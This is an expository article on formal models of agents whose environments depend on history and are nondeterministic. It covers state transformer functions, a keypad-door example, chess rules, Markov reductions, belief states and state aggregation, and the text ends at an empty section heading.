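# History-dependent and nondeterministic environments in formal models of agents

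## Agents, environments and runs

History dependence and nondeterminism are two properties that an agent's environment can have in a formal model. An agent is anything that keeps choosing actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person, and its environment is everything outside it that those actions affect. An environment is history-dependent when the possible results of an action depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. For example, the second dose of a drug can act differently from the first. An environment is nondeterministic when an action taken at a given point has more than one possible result, as when a thrown die can land six ways.

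Many mathematical models of choice over time leave out history dependence. In a Markov decision process, the most common of these, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The model that includes both history dependence and nondeterminism comes from research on multi-agent systems, largely by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter by Wooldridge, still made the set of possible next states depend only on the current state and action. From 2000 onwards, Wooldridge published papers, some with Paul Dunne, in which the environment's response can depend on the whole sequence of past states and actions. The papers are about how hard it is to determine whether any agent can do a given task. The same model appears in Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, and university courses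 still teach it. *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024) presents the definitions more carefully than most sources.

### The two functions

The model starts from two finite sets. E contains the states the environment can be in, and Ac contains the actions the agent can take. At any moment the environment is in exactly one state. The agent acts, the environment moves to a next state, the agent acts again, and so on. A run, or history, is the sequence of states and actions up to some moment:

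e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂ –α₂→ …

A run can end in a state, with the agent to act next, or in an action, with the next state not yet determined. R^E denotes the set of runs that end in a state, and R^Ac the set that end in an action.

The state transformer function represents the environment's behaviour:

τ : R^Ac → 2^E

Here 2^E is the set of all subsets of E. Given a run that ends in an action, τ returns the set of states that may come next. Exactly one of them will occur, and the agent does not know in advance which. An environment is a triple (E, e₀, τ), where e₀ is the initial state.

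The environment can be history-dependent because τ takes a whole run as input, so two runs that end in the same state and the same action can still have different continuations. It can also be nondeterministic, since τ outputs a set, which may contain more than one continuation. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (2003), Stewart identifies these two features as the essential difference between problems about agents and many similar problems in automated planning and program verification.

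The definition allows environments to be history dependent and nondeterministic but does not require it. An environment is Markov if τ depends only on the last state and action, and deterministic if τ never returns more than one state. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, accordingly distinguish all four combinations of these properties. Teaching material tends to make a stronger claim than the definition supports. For example, Payne (2013) states in *Intelligent Agents*, lecture slides that follow Wooldridge, that environments are history dependent and non-deterministic.

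The function τ may also return the empty set, in which case no state can follow and the run is over ("Game over" in Payne's slides). Leuştean lets a run end on the action that has no successor. Laurence and colleagues use a slightly neater convention, in which a run has terminated if it ends in a state from which no action has a possible successor. The agent then returns a special symbol to mark the end of its operation.

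Apart from that symbol, the agent is a function in the other direction, from runs that end in a state to actions:

Ag : R^E → Ac

The agent function, or policy, is deterministic because the same run always leads to the same action. All the uncertainty in the model therefore comes from the environment. An agent function can use every detail of the run or hardly any of it. An agent whose action depends only on the current state is called a reactive agent. A thermostat is one example, since it switches the heating on or off according to the present temperature alone.

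In Wooldridge's 1999 chapter, the agent's input is a sequence of past states without its past actions. This omission matters little for a deterministic agent, because it could always work out from the states what it did at each step. However, it does matter whether the environment depends on the whole run or only on the current state.

An agent and an environment together form a system. A sequence e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, … is a run of the system if it meets these conditions:

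- e₀ is the environment's initial state;
- each action is the one the agent function gives for the run so far, αᵤ = Ag(e₀, α₀, …, eᵤ);
- each later state is one that τ allows, eᵤ ∈ τ(e₀, α₀, …, αᵤ₋₁).

R(Ag, Env) is the set of all finished runs of agent Ag in environment Env. In a deterministic environment where every run ends, this set has one member. In a nondeterministic environment, runs can branch wherever τ returns two or more states.

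### A door with a keypad

Suppose a person stands at a door with a keypad and half remembers the code. The states are *outside*, *inside* and *alarm*, and the initial state is *outside*. The actions are *try* and *wait*. Waiting changes nothing. Each of the first two tries may open the door or may leave the person outside, but a third try always sets off the alarm. The episode ends when the person gets in or the alarm sounds, and in any case after three decisions. (Stewart's word for an environment with such a cap on the number of actions is "bounded".)

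The whole of τ fits in a small table.

| Run so far | Next action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| still outside, no tries or one try made | try | {outside, inside} |
| still outside, two tries made | try | {alarm} |
| still outside, any number of tries made | wait | {outside} |
| already inside, alarm already sounding, or three decisions already taken | either | ∅ |

Written out for a person who tries and fails, tries and fails again, and then tries once more, the values are:

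τ(outside –try→) = {outside, inside}

τ(outside –try→ outside –try→) = {outside, inside}

τ(outside –try→ outside –try→ outside –try→) = {alarm}

A person who had waited twice would face something else on the third decision:

τ(outside –wait→ outside –wait→ outside –try→) = {outside, inside}

The last two runs are equally long, and both end with the person outside and pressing the keys. They differ only in their earlier actions, but they have different possible next states, so the environment is history-dependent. It is also nondeterministic, because the first try has two possible results.

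Now take the agent that keeps trying, that is, the agent function with the value *try* for every unfinished run. It has three possible runs:

1. outside –try→ inside
2. outside –try→ outside –try→ inside
3. outside –try→ outside –try→ outside –try→ alarm

The agent function also has values for runs that the agent never produces, such as outside –wait→ outside, which can't occur because this agent never waits. Another agent could have the value *wait* there, agree with the first everywhere else, and still produce exactly the same runs in every environment. Wooldridge calls two such agents "behaviourally equivalent", although they are different functions.

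### Tasks, and what counts as success

The model so far gives the agent no goal. The simplest way to add one is to sort runs into successes and failures, and two kinds of task cover many cases. An achievement task has a set G of goal states, and a run succeeds if some state in G occurs in it. A maintenance task has a set B of bad states, and a run succeeds if no state in B ever occurs. Stewart's examples are, respectively, an Internet search that should find its data or report failure within a reasonable time, and a web crawler that must never get access to data for which it has no security clearance. People usually want a goal state reached soon, but they want bad states avoided indefinitely.

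An agent in a nondeterministic environment has many possible runs, and some may succeed while others fail. Leuştean defines success both pessimistically, where every possible run must succeed, and optimistically, where one successful run is enough. The complexity papers use the pessimistic definition, which amounts to treating the environment as an opponent. The agent moves, the opponent picks any state that τ allows, and the agent solves the task if it has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent picks. The game is a way to require guaranteed success, and nothing in the definition of τ requires the environment to be hostile.

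Under the pessimistic standard, no agent can accomplish the achievement task with G = {inside} on the keypad door, because τ allows the first two tries to fail and the third try never opens the door. Any agent that tries at most twice accomplishes the maintenance task with B = {alarm}. An agent that keeps trying and one that gives up after two failures therefore both fail the achievement task, but only the one that gives up accomplishes the maintenance task, since the one that keeps trying sometimes ends up with the alarm ringing. Leuştean also mentions combined tasks, in which the agent must reach a state in G while avoiding every state in B.

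The optimistic standard is too lenient. Both agents accomplish the achievement task under it, and so does an agent that waits twice and makes one attempt at the last moment. A definition that ranks these agents must account for how likely each run is.

### Adding probabilities

The set τ(r) contains no information about which of its members is the likelier. General reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards in environments about which the theory assumes very little, puts a probability distribution in its place. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, divide time into cycles. In cycle k the agent performs an action yₖ and then receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Write xₖ for the observation and reward together, and z₍<k₎ for everything that happened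 before cycle k, actions included. The environment is a function μ, and

μ(xₖ | z₍<k₎ yₖ)

is the probability that xₖ comes next, given the whole history and the current action. The policy π can be random too, with π(yₖ | z₍<k₎) as the probability of action yₖ after that history. The probability of a complete history is the product of all these factors in order:

π(y₁) · μ(x₁ | y₁) · … · π(yₖ | z₍<k₎) · μ(xₖ | z₍<k₎ yₖ)

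Ryabko and Hutter soon drop the random policies, on the ground that some deterministic policy always achieves the highest value.

Their framework includes the agent's observations but no environment states. When the agent observes the state, as at the keypad, τ can be derived from μ. Let μ(e | r) be the probability that state e follows a run r that ends in an action. Then τ(r) is the set of states e for which μ(e | r) is greater than zero. Every stochastic environment therefore determines a τ, but many different μ share the same τ.

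Payne's slides introduce environments as history-dependent but then compute the probability of a run as P(e₁ | e₀, α₀) · P(e₂ | e₁, α₁) · …, where each factor is conditional on only the latest state and action. This is the formula for a Markov environment. It fails in the keypad example because P(alarm | outside, try) has no single value; the probability is 0 on the first two tries and 1 on the third.

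The product formula also separates the agent from the environment, because the μ factors depend on the actions taken and not on the policy that selected them. One of Payne's exercises breaks this rule, presumably by accident. Two agents take the same action in the same initial state, but a certain next state has probability 0.5 for one of them and 0.1 for the other. No μ of the kind just defined can produce those numbers, because the environment would have to respond to the agent's policy as well as to the action.

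Researchers still use history-based definitions of this kind. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an environment as a function from histories ending in an action to probability distributions over observations, so it replaces the set that τ returns with a distribution. Agents in that paper may also act at random, which makes the definition symmetric, and exchanging actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. Wooldridge's version lacks this symmetry because only the environment has several possible responses. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this level of generality on the grounds that a theory would ideally constrain only what passes between agent and environment, without requiring the environment's inner workings to have the Markov property or any other structure.

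Authors differ most in how they define reward. In Ryabko and Hutter's model, the environment supplies it along with the observation. *Rethinking the Foundations* computes it from the latest action and observation, and *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) computes it from the entire history and the action. The keypad door needs only a payoff at the end, based on the final state: 1 for inside, 0 for outside and −3 for the alarm.

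In the stochastic version of the door, each of the first two tries succeeds with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. Thus μ(inside | r) = μ(outside | r) = 1/2 when r ends in a first or second try, and μ(alarm | r) = 1 when r ends in a third. The agent that keeps trying is deterministic, so its factors in the product all equal 1. It gets in at the first try with probability 1/2, gets in at the second with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and sets off the alarm with probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/4. By the probabilistic measure of success, which Leuştean lists beside the other two, it accomplishes the achievement task with probability 3/4. Its expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by these probabilities, is 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · (−3) = 0, the same as for an agent that never touches the keypad.

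## Environments whose response depends on the whole history

An environment is history-dependent when two runs that end in the same state and the same action have different possible continuations. In symbols, R^Ac contains two runs r and r′ with the same last state and the same last action for which

τ(r) ≠ τ(r′)

In a stochastic environment, the condition is that μ(· | r) and μ(· | r′) differ, which means at least one next state is more probable after r than after r′. An environment with no such pair of runs is Markov.

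Two runs that end in the same state and action but have different continuations are enough to prove history dependence. At the keypad door, for example, two runs end in a try on the third decision, one after two tries and the other after two waits. Proving that an environment is Markov requires showing that all runs ending in a given state and action have the same continuation. Agreement among the observed runs alone doesn't prove this, since other runs might continue differently.

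The two runs may differ in that one of them has no continuation. Laurence and colleagues give an example with six states in which the agent is not allowed to perform any action twice. An agent that reached e₂ by performing α₀ and then α₂ can't use α₂ again to move on to e₃, though it could if it had reached e₂ without α₂.

τ can be Markov even when μ is history-dependent. Suppose the environment has no alarm and no limit of three decisions, and the keys stick after their first use. The first try then succeeds with probability 1/2 and every later one with probability 1/4. The set of possible results of a try is always {outside, inside}, so τ is Markov, but μ is history-dependent because the probabilities depend on whether there was an earlier try. If μ is Markov, τ must be too, because μ determines τ.

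### The chess board as an incomplete state

Let the state of a chess game be the position of the pieces together with whose turn it is. Now take two games that both begin 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. g3 g6 3. Bg2 Bg7 and continue differently:

- knights out and back: 4. Nc3 Nc6 5. Nb1 Nb8
- rooks out and back: 4. Rg1 Rg8 5. Rh1 Rh8

After five moves, the pieces stand on the same squares in both games, and it is White's turn. White wants to castle, which means moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting that rook on the king's other side. Under the international chess federation's rules for play from 2023 (FIDE, 2022), a player can't castle with a rook that has already moved, so White can castle on the king's side in the game with the knight moves but not in the game with the rook moves.

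Draws by repetition also depend on the past. Under FIDE's *Article 9*, a player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, and the game ends in a draw automatically at the fifth. Two positions count as the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares and the same moves are possible. In the knight game, the position after move five is the second appearance of the position after move three. In the rook game it is a new position, because the players have since lost castling rights. If both sides now move a knight out and back, White can claim a draw in the knight game but not in the rook game.

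Chess players usually write down a position in a one-line notation called FEN. Its first field gives only the placement of the pieces. *RetroChessBench* (2026) points out that this leaves open whose turn it is, who may castle and whether a pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured *en passant*, which is legal only on the next move. The remaining fields supply these facts, but even the full notation omits the earlier positions needed to judge a repetition. Walker and Lyons (2026) note the same omission in *Chess-World-Model*, where they tested whether sequence models can work out the state of a game from its moves, using a state that contains everything in FEN. By contrast, the input to the chess program AlphaZero contained the last eight positions, the castling rights, a repetition count and the number of moves without progress, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play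 with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that the best policy in chess depends only on the current state. This is true only if the state includes, besides the board, the facts about earlier moves that the rules depend on.

History dependence need not change what an agent can achieve. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, argues that repetition does not change the game-theoretic value of chess, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. This is roughly because a player who can force checkmate can choose moves that bring it steadily closer, so that no position occurs twice.

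### Four things that history dependence is not

In a partially observable environment, the agent doesn't fully see the state. In the usual model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the hidden states follow a Markov rule, but the agent gets only partial or noisy information about them. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that data from such an environment will look history-dependent even though the underlying states are not. Suppose a person knows that the code for a door without an alarm is A, B, C or D, each equally likely. Entering B opens the door with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/3 if A has already failed, and 0 if B has already failed. These probabilities depend on past attempts because the person can't see the code. If the state includes the code, the result of each attempt depends only on the current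 state and the action.

The alarmed door is different because earlier tries still matter even though the model has only three states and the person always knows the current one. Distinguishing a hidden code from a genuine dependence on the past requires a model with states. Ryabko and Hutter's framework has no states, so it treats the two as the same environment whenever they give the same probabilities.

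Change over time is a special case of history dependence, because the length of a run is part of its history. Pushing a shop door that unlocks at nine has different results before and after nine. The keypad's limit of three decisions is another example. Comparing runs of equal length can show whether anything besides elapsed time affects the response. Both keypad runs have three decisions, and both chess games have five moves by each side, so elapsed time can't explain the difference in either case.

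Whether an agent uses its memory is a separate question from whether its environment depends on history. Learning algorithms normally choose actions based on everything they have recorded, even when the environment is Markov, since otherwise they could not learn. Gazi and colleagues find it confusing that researchers often give a type of environment and a class of algorithms the same name. Conversely, an agent without memory can succeed in a history-dependent environment. In the example where no action may occur twice, Laurence and colleagues describe a reactive agent that always reaches the goal e₂.

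Finally, a goal can depend on the past even when the environment does not. A tourist who wants to see both the cathedral and the museum must remember which one is left, but the streets lead to the same places either way. The simulator in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) computes the next state from the current one, while the measure of the agent's performance may depend on the whole sequence of states. Luo and colleagues similarly separate the environment from the task, and count the reward and any time limit as part of the task. By that division, the limit of three decisions belongs to the task rather than to the keypad door. If the reward comes from the environment, as in Ryabko and Hutter's model, a reward that depends on the past makes the environment history-dependent too.

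### Why assume it

Markov models are simpler, so assuming that an environment's response depends on the whole history needs a justification. One reason is that modellers usually name states by what they can see, such as the board or the fact that somebody is outside, and these labels leave out facts that affect what happens next. In *Making Chess Markovian*, the blogger gauthamk02 correctly concludes that whether a system is Markovian often depends less on the system than on how people represent its state, so nobody can call an environment history-dependent without first saying what its states are. But correcting the labels requires knowing which facts are missing. The rules of chess list them, whereas Ryabko and Hutter observe that in many real problems there is no information about the environment's states, and then the modeller has only the past observations and actions.

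An environment's response may also depend on history because environments often contain other agents that remember. A shopkeeper may refuse credit to a customer who once failed to pay. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines agents and environments symmetrically, so any agent that uses its memory is a history-dependent environment for the agents that interact with it. Other agents may also be learning. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that assume a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed, therefore perform poorly among other learners, especially when interests partly conflict.

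Seven's model of chess with clocks is a small example. Both players think while one player's clock runs, and each can use only moves they have prepared. In one case, the first player needs two units of time to prepare an attack, but if the attack comes after three units or more, the opponent can have a defence ready. The attack therefore wins only after exactly two units of thought, although the board does not change during that time.

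The objection here is that another agent's memory is itself a state of the world, so the environment is Markov after all, with part of its state inside somebody's head. Seven's model in fact takes this way out. Each player's preparation belongs to a state that both players can see, and working backwards from the end of the game then gives the solution. Seven adds that this would generally fail if the preparation were private. In most dealings with other people it is private. (Later sections consider opponents who remember only a limited stretch of the past.)

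An environment's response can also depend on wear, resources and permissions, which past actions change. A tool gets blunt, a budget runs out, and a rook that has moved once can never castle. Gazi and colleagues consider phone apps that send people health prompts, where badly delivered prompts may lead someone to delete the app. In such cases the response usually depends on the past only through a few quantities, such as the money left or the number of prompts sent. Histories that agree on those quantities are interchangeable, so a modeller who knows what the quantities are can track them instead of the full history.

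The remaining argument for the general definition is that one proof can cover both history-dependent and Markov environments. The definition includes Markov environments, so a guarantee proved for every environment it covers also holds for them. Hardness and impossibility results do not necessarily carry over, because a problem that is hard or impossible to solve for history-dependent environments in general may still be easy for Markov ones.

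The most serious objection to all of these arguments is that an assumption this general predicts almost nothing. With three states and two actions, a Markov τ has only six values to learn. If τ may depend on the whole run, the first ten decisions allow about 24 million different runs from a fixed initial state, and each could have its own continuation. An agent also never meets the same run twice, because its run gets longer with every step. It therefore can't infer anything about what comes next from what it has observed, unless some further assumption connects one run with another.

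Researchers who allow unlimited dependence on history add other restrictions to prove that an agent can learn. Ryabko and Hutter do not limit how far back the dependence reaches, but their main theorem requires that an agent can recover from past mistakes reasonably fast. Meulemans and colleagues do not assume that the environment is Markov or stationary, but they require the agent's initial hypotheses to include the true one.

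### From the last step to the whole run

The simplest restriction limits how far back the dependence reaches. An environment depends only on the last m steps if any two runs that agree on their last m state–action pairs have the same continuation. Runs with fewer than m steps agree only if they are identical. When m = 1, this is the Markov condition. With three states and two actions, there are at most 6 combinations to learn for m = 1, 36 for m = 2 and 216 for m = 3.

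The table lists the restrictions from strongest to weakest, and each row allows everything the rows above it allow. The examples are versions of the keypad door without the limit of three decisions.

| What the next states depend on | A lock of this kind | A rule of this kind in chess |
|---|---|---|
| the current state and action (Markov) | any try may succeed or fail | how a bishop moves |
| the last m steps | the third try in a row sets off the alarm, and a wait clears the count (m = 3) | *en passant* |
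| a fixed amount of information from any time in the past | the third try ever sets off the alarm | castling |
| the entire run | the door opens when the second half of the person's actions exactly repeats the first half | none |

For the lock that counts every try, no value of m is large enough for the last m steps to always predict the response. If one person tries the lock twice and then waits m times, and another person only waits, their last m steps are identical. But if both then try the lock, only the first person sets off the alarm. A count of the tries so far would still be enough to predict the result.

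How far back a response depends on the history is therefore separate from how much information it depends on. In chess, the right to castle can depend on a rook move made hundreds of moves earlier, but Walker and Lyons record all the castling rights in four yes-or-no labels. Detecting a repetition requires a record of every position since the last capture or pawn move, but nothing earlier. Positions from before then cannot return, because captures permanently reduce the number of pieces and pawns never move backwards. FIDE's rules also limit this stretch by ending the game in a draw once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or pawn move.

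### The Markov assumption in practice

Two surveys from 2026 describe a gap between the general definition and the methods in use. Gazi and colleagues begin with an environment in which each state and reward may depend on the entire history, then report that researchers develop and analyse most reinforcement learning methods under additional assumptions, the most familiar being the Markov property. Luo and colleagues, who analysed more than 2,000 publications, call the Markov decision process a convenient abstraction and write that many modern environments violate the Markov assumption, particularly those that involve language, memory or tool use.

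Luo and colleagues write the environment's transition probabilities in the Markov form, P(s′ | s, a), so the past affects the next state only through the current one. They can do this because they let a state be as large as the text of a whole dialogue.

*Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) lets the next observation depend on all past observations and actions, but gives the agent only a finite set of internal states and a rule for updating them. The problem is to choose that rule together with the policy, because the policy is limited by how well the agent summarizes the past. Gazi and colleagues also mention the opposite extreme, in which the state is the entire history. The environment is then always Markov, but the states may be too large to use.

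## Replacing the history with a larger state

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, concedes in passing that treating the whole history as the state "formally makes every P an MDP", where P is any environment and an MDP is a Markov decision process. If so, Markov and history-dependent environments may differ only in how people describe them.

It does always work. Given an environment (E, e₀, τ), define a new environment (E′, e₀′, τ′) as follows:

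- E′ is R^E, the set of runs that end in a state;
- e₀′ is the run that consists of e₀ alone;
- τ′(r, α) contains the run r –α→ e for every e in τ(r –α→).

The new environment is Markov because τ′ uses only the current state r and the action α. It also has the same runs as the old one, apart from notation. The old run e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂ corresponds to the new run whose states are e₀, then e₀ –α₀→ e₁, then e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂. A step is possible in one environment exactly when the matching step is possible in the other, so by induction on length, the runs correspond one to one. In a stochastic environment, the new state r –α→ e has probability μ(e | r –α→). Corresponding runs then have equal probabilities, and every policy has the same expected payoff in both environments.

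In the new environment every agent is reactive, because the run that its agent function takes as input is now the current state. The agent still has to remember as much as before. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook section, points out that an agent has no direct access to its history and can use only what it has remembered.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, use the same construction for a stronger theorem, which states that Markov and non-Markov decision processes form equivalent categories. This would mean that translating a model into the other class and back returns the same model up to relabelling. The theorem can't be right as stated, because the round trip turns states into histories, so a Markov model with two states comes back with infinitely many, and relabelling can't change the number of states. The construction still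 shows that every history-dependent environment has a Markov counterpart with the same runs, but the counterpart can be far larger.

### What the larger state costs

The keypad door has three states. With its limit of three decisions, it has 21 runs that end in a state, so the new environment has 21 states. Without the limit, the new environment would have infinitely many states, violating the model's requirement that E be finite.

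The number of histories grows quickly even for short runs. With three states and two actions, each step adds one of six combinations of action and next state. There are therefore 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible ten-step histories, each a separate state in the larger model.

Agents usually learn a Markov environment by counting how often each next state follows a given state and action. When the state is the whole history, no state repeats within a run, so no count exceeds one. An agent that could restart from e₀ would see some histories more than once, but if all ten-step sequences were equally likely, a particular one would occur about once in 60 million runs.

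Hutter notes the same problem in the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In a Markov model with few states, these equations refer to one another and can be solved together. When the states are histories, each equation refers only to the values of longer histories, so any finite set of equations depends on values outside the set.

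Even if the environment is called Markov, the agent still needs an assumption that connects one history with another, for example that an extra wait at the keypad makes no difference to the next try.

### The smallest state that is enough

A state can ignore any difference between histories that doesn't affect the future. Two histories that end in the same state are equivalent if, for every finite sequence of future actions, the same sequences of states can follow both. In a stochastic environment, the probabilities of those sequences must also match. The two chess games with the knight and rook moves are not equivalent, since White can castle kingside in only one of them.

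Each class of equivalent histories can serve as a single state. If two equivalent histories continue with the same action and the same next state, they remain equivalent, because anything that can follow the longer histories was already part of what could follow the shorter ones. The agent therefore needs only the old class, its latest action and the new state to work out the new class. No coarser grouping that still determines the current state would be Markov, because it would put two histories that are not equivalent in the same group, and some sequence of actions would have different possible consequences depending on which of the two had occurred.

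If the keypad example has no limit of three decisions, the past matters only through the number of earlier tries, and only while the person is outside. Splitting the state *outside* into three according to that number gives five states in all.

| State | After *try* | After *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| outside, no tries | {outside with one try, inside} | {outside, no tries} |
| outside, one try | {outside with two tries, inside} | {outside, one try} |
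| outside, two tries | {alarm} | {outside, two tries} |
| inside | ∅ | ∅ |
| alarm | ∅ | ∅ |

The definition compares only histories that end in the same state. Otherwise *inside* and *alarm* would merge, because nothing can follow either of them. Restoring the limit of three decisions raises the total from five to eight, still well below 21, because the number of decisions left then matters too.

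People can choose what to call a state, but once they fix what the agent observes and can do, the environment determines the number of equivalence classes of histories. History dependence is therefore more than a matter of description. The environment is Markov in its original states exactly when all histories that end in the same state are equivalent.

Some environments have infinitely many classes. Suppose a door may open on a prime-numbered try and never opens on any other. Take two people who are still outside after m and n tries, with m less than n, and let d = n − m. If their histories were equivalent, then for every number k above m, k would be prime exactly when k + d was. Take a prime p greater than m and keep adding d. Every result would have to be prime, but after p additions the result is p + pd = p(1 + d), which is not prime. So no two counts are equivalent, and the door needs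 a separate state for each. The person has to remember only the number of tries, but that number has no upper limit, so no fixed amount of memory will always be enough to store it.

### Summaries that preserve every prediction

The classes show what an agent would need to track, but finding them requires knowing the environment. Researchers have developed several ways to summarize the history under more specific assumptions.

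In a POMDP, the agent can track a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the history. If b(s) is the current probability of hidden state s, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts where the hidden state has moved, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the observation. The agent must know or learn both sets of probabilities to do this, as *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) explains. When it has them, it loses nothing by choosing its actions from the belief state alone. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) recovers this classical result as a special case of its own.

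For the door whose unknown code is A, B, C or D, the belief starts at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) once A has failed. The order and repetition of failed attempts don't matter, so a person who is still outside can have only 15 different beliefs, one for each non-empty set of remaining codes, however long they have been trying. In other environments, there can be infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two hidden states, because a belief is a list of probabilities.

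Hidden states are part of the modeller's theory, and nobody observes them. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed a summary made only of predictions about things the agent can do and observe. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent carries out those actions. At the keypad with success probability 1/2, two tests are enough to tell the three versions of *outside* apart:

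| State | One try gets in | A try fails and the next gets in |
|---|---|---|
| no tries | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| one try | 1/2 | 0 |
| two tries | 0 | 0 |

In general, an environment can be described by an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every possible test. Equivalent histories have identical rows. There may be a finite set of columns such that every other column is a weighted sum of them. The tests in a smallest such set are called core tests, and their number is the environment's linear dimension.

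Littman and colleagues proved that an environment never needs more core tests than there are hidden states in its smallest POMDP. Some environments need only finitely many core tests even though no finite POMDP describes them, as *Predictive State Representations* (2012) shows. The method therefore covers strictly more environments than finite POMDPs do. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) shows that n core tests describe exactly the environments of linear dimension n. Littman and colleagues also suggested that states defined by core tests may be easier to learn because they refer to data. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorems, which are about the size of the summary.

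Regular decision processes, which Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in 2019, assume that a finite automaton can summarize the history. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) uses a definition in which the automaton starts in a known state and moves after each action and observation. Its current state and the next action determine the probabilities of the next observation. The five-state keypad is a regular decision process, but the prime-numbered door is not. Someone who knows the automaton can always work out its state from the history, whereas in a POMDP the agent may stay uncertain about the hidden state forever.

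Brafman and De Giacomo originally wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a language for statements such as "there have been two tries since the start". *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) uses automata directly and notes that they can express everything the logic can. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adds that regular decision processes can express no more than finite Markov decision processes. Their advantage is that a short rule about the past can replace a long list of states.

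An agent that doesn't know the automaton has to infer it, and more data doesn't always help. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from past records whether lateness on that route tends to persist, because they include no shipments on it from the period right after a late delivery. Similarly, a person who never tries a keypad more than twice can't find out whether the third try sets off an alarm.

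Murjani and Patel prove the general point with a maze that has two actions. In one model, the first observation is a cue, left or right, and the action *run* later reveals the same cue. In the other, every observation is an independent fair coin toss. Waiting produces a coin toss in both models, so an agent that always waits never gets evidence about which model is true, even though it reaches every state of the automaton. The sequence "wait, see left, run, see right" would show that the second model is true, since it has probability 0 in the first model and 1/4 in the second.

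Murjani and Patel's algorithm takes two candidate models and a policy, and determines whether data from that policy could ever distinguish the models. If the models differ somewhere the policy can reach, the algorithm returns the situation and action that reveal the difference. An earlier guarantee for learning regular decision processes from recorded data assumes that the data can be used to distinguish the relevant histories. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and that it held in all three after they added the experiment their algorithm identified.

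### Summaries that preserve only what affects reward

Beliefs, core tests and automaton states keep enough information to predict everything the agent might observe. The agent may need less information to act well. *Agents and Environments* describes a household agent that buys toilet paper when the price is well below its average over the last 20 days. The agent must store 20 prices to compute that average exactly. It could instead store a single running estimate that shifts a little with every new price. This estimate gives recent prices more weight, but it will often lead to the same purchases.

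In Hutter's theory of state aggregation, a function φ assigns each history to one of finitely many states. The usual requirement is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, which makes the smaller process Markov. Hutter proves that the best policy for this process is then also best for the original environment.

The main theorem drops this requirement and allows φ to merge two histories if each action has nearly the same optimal value in both. An action's optimal value is the expected total reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay. Averaging over the merged histories gives an artificial Markov model. If the merged values differ by at most ε, the best policy for that model falls short of the optimal value in the real environment by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

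One of Hutter's examples shows how two situations can have equal values but different futures. With γ = 1/2, the first gives a reward of 1/6 now and leads with equal probability to a state worth 2/3 or a state worth 4/3. The second gives no reward now and always leads to a state worth 4/3. Both situations are worth 2/3. Merging them breaks the Markov property, because the chance of reaching a state worth 4/3 is 1/2 from the first and 1 from the second, but an agent that merges them still gets the right values.

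Merging histories that have the same best action can still make a worse action look better. In another of Hutter's examples, only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0). Action α earns 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β earns 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. Action α is better in both states. But if the two states are merged, always taking α appears to earn 1/6 per step, because the agent is nearly always in state 0, while always taking β appears to earn 1/4. An agent using the merged model would therefore choose β.

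Hutter also derives a limit on the number of states that applies to every environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, a set of actions A and an acceptable loss of ε′, no more than

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

states are needed. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1 out of a possible total of 10, this gives nine million. That is a large number, but it doesn't grow with the length of the history, and it covers even the prime-numbered door.

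φ sorts histories by their optimal values, but as Hutter admits, an agent that knew those values would already know how to act. The theorem is therefore useful only if a learning method can search through candidate summaries and find one that happens to group histories with similar values. The method then doesn't have to check whether the resulting process is Markov. This may also help explain why algorithms designed for Markov environments sometimes work well in non-Markov ones.

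### Experiments with learned memory

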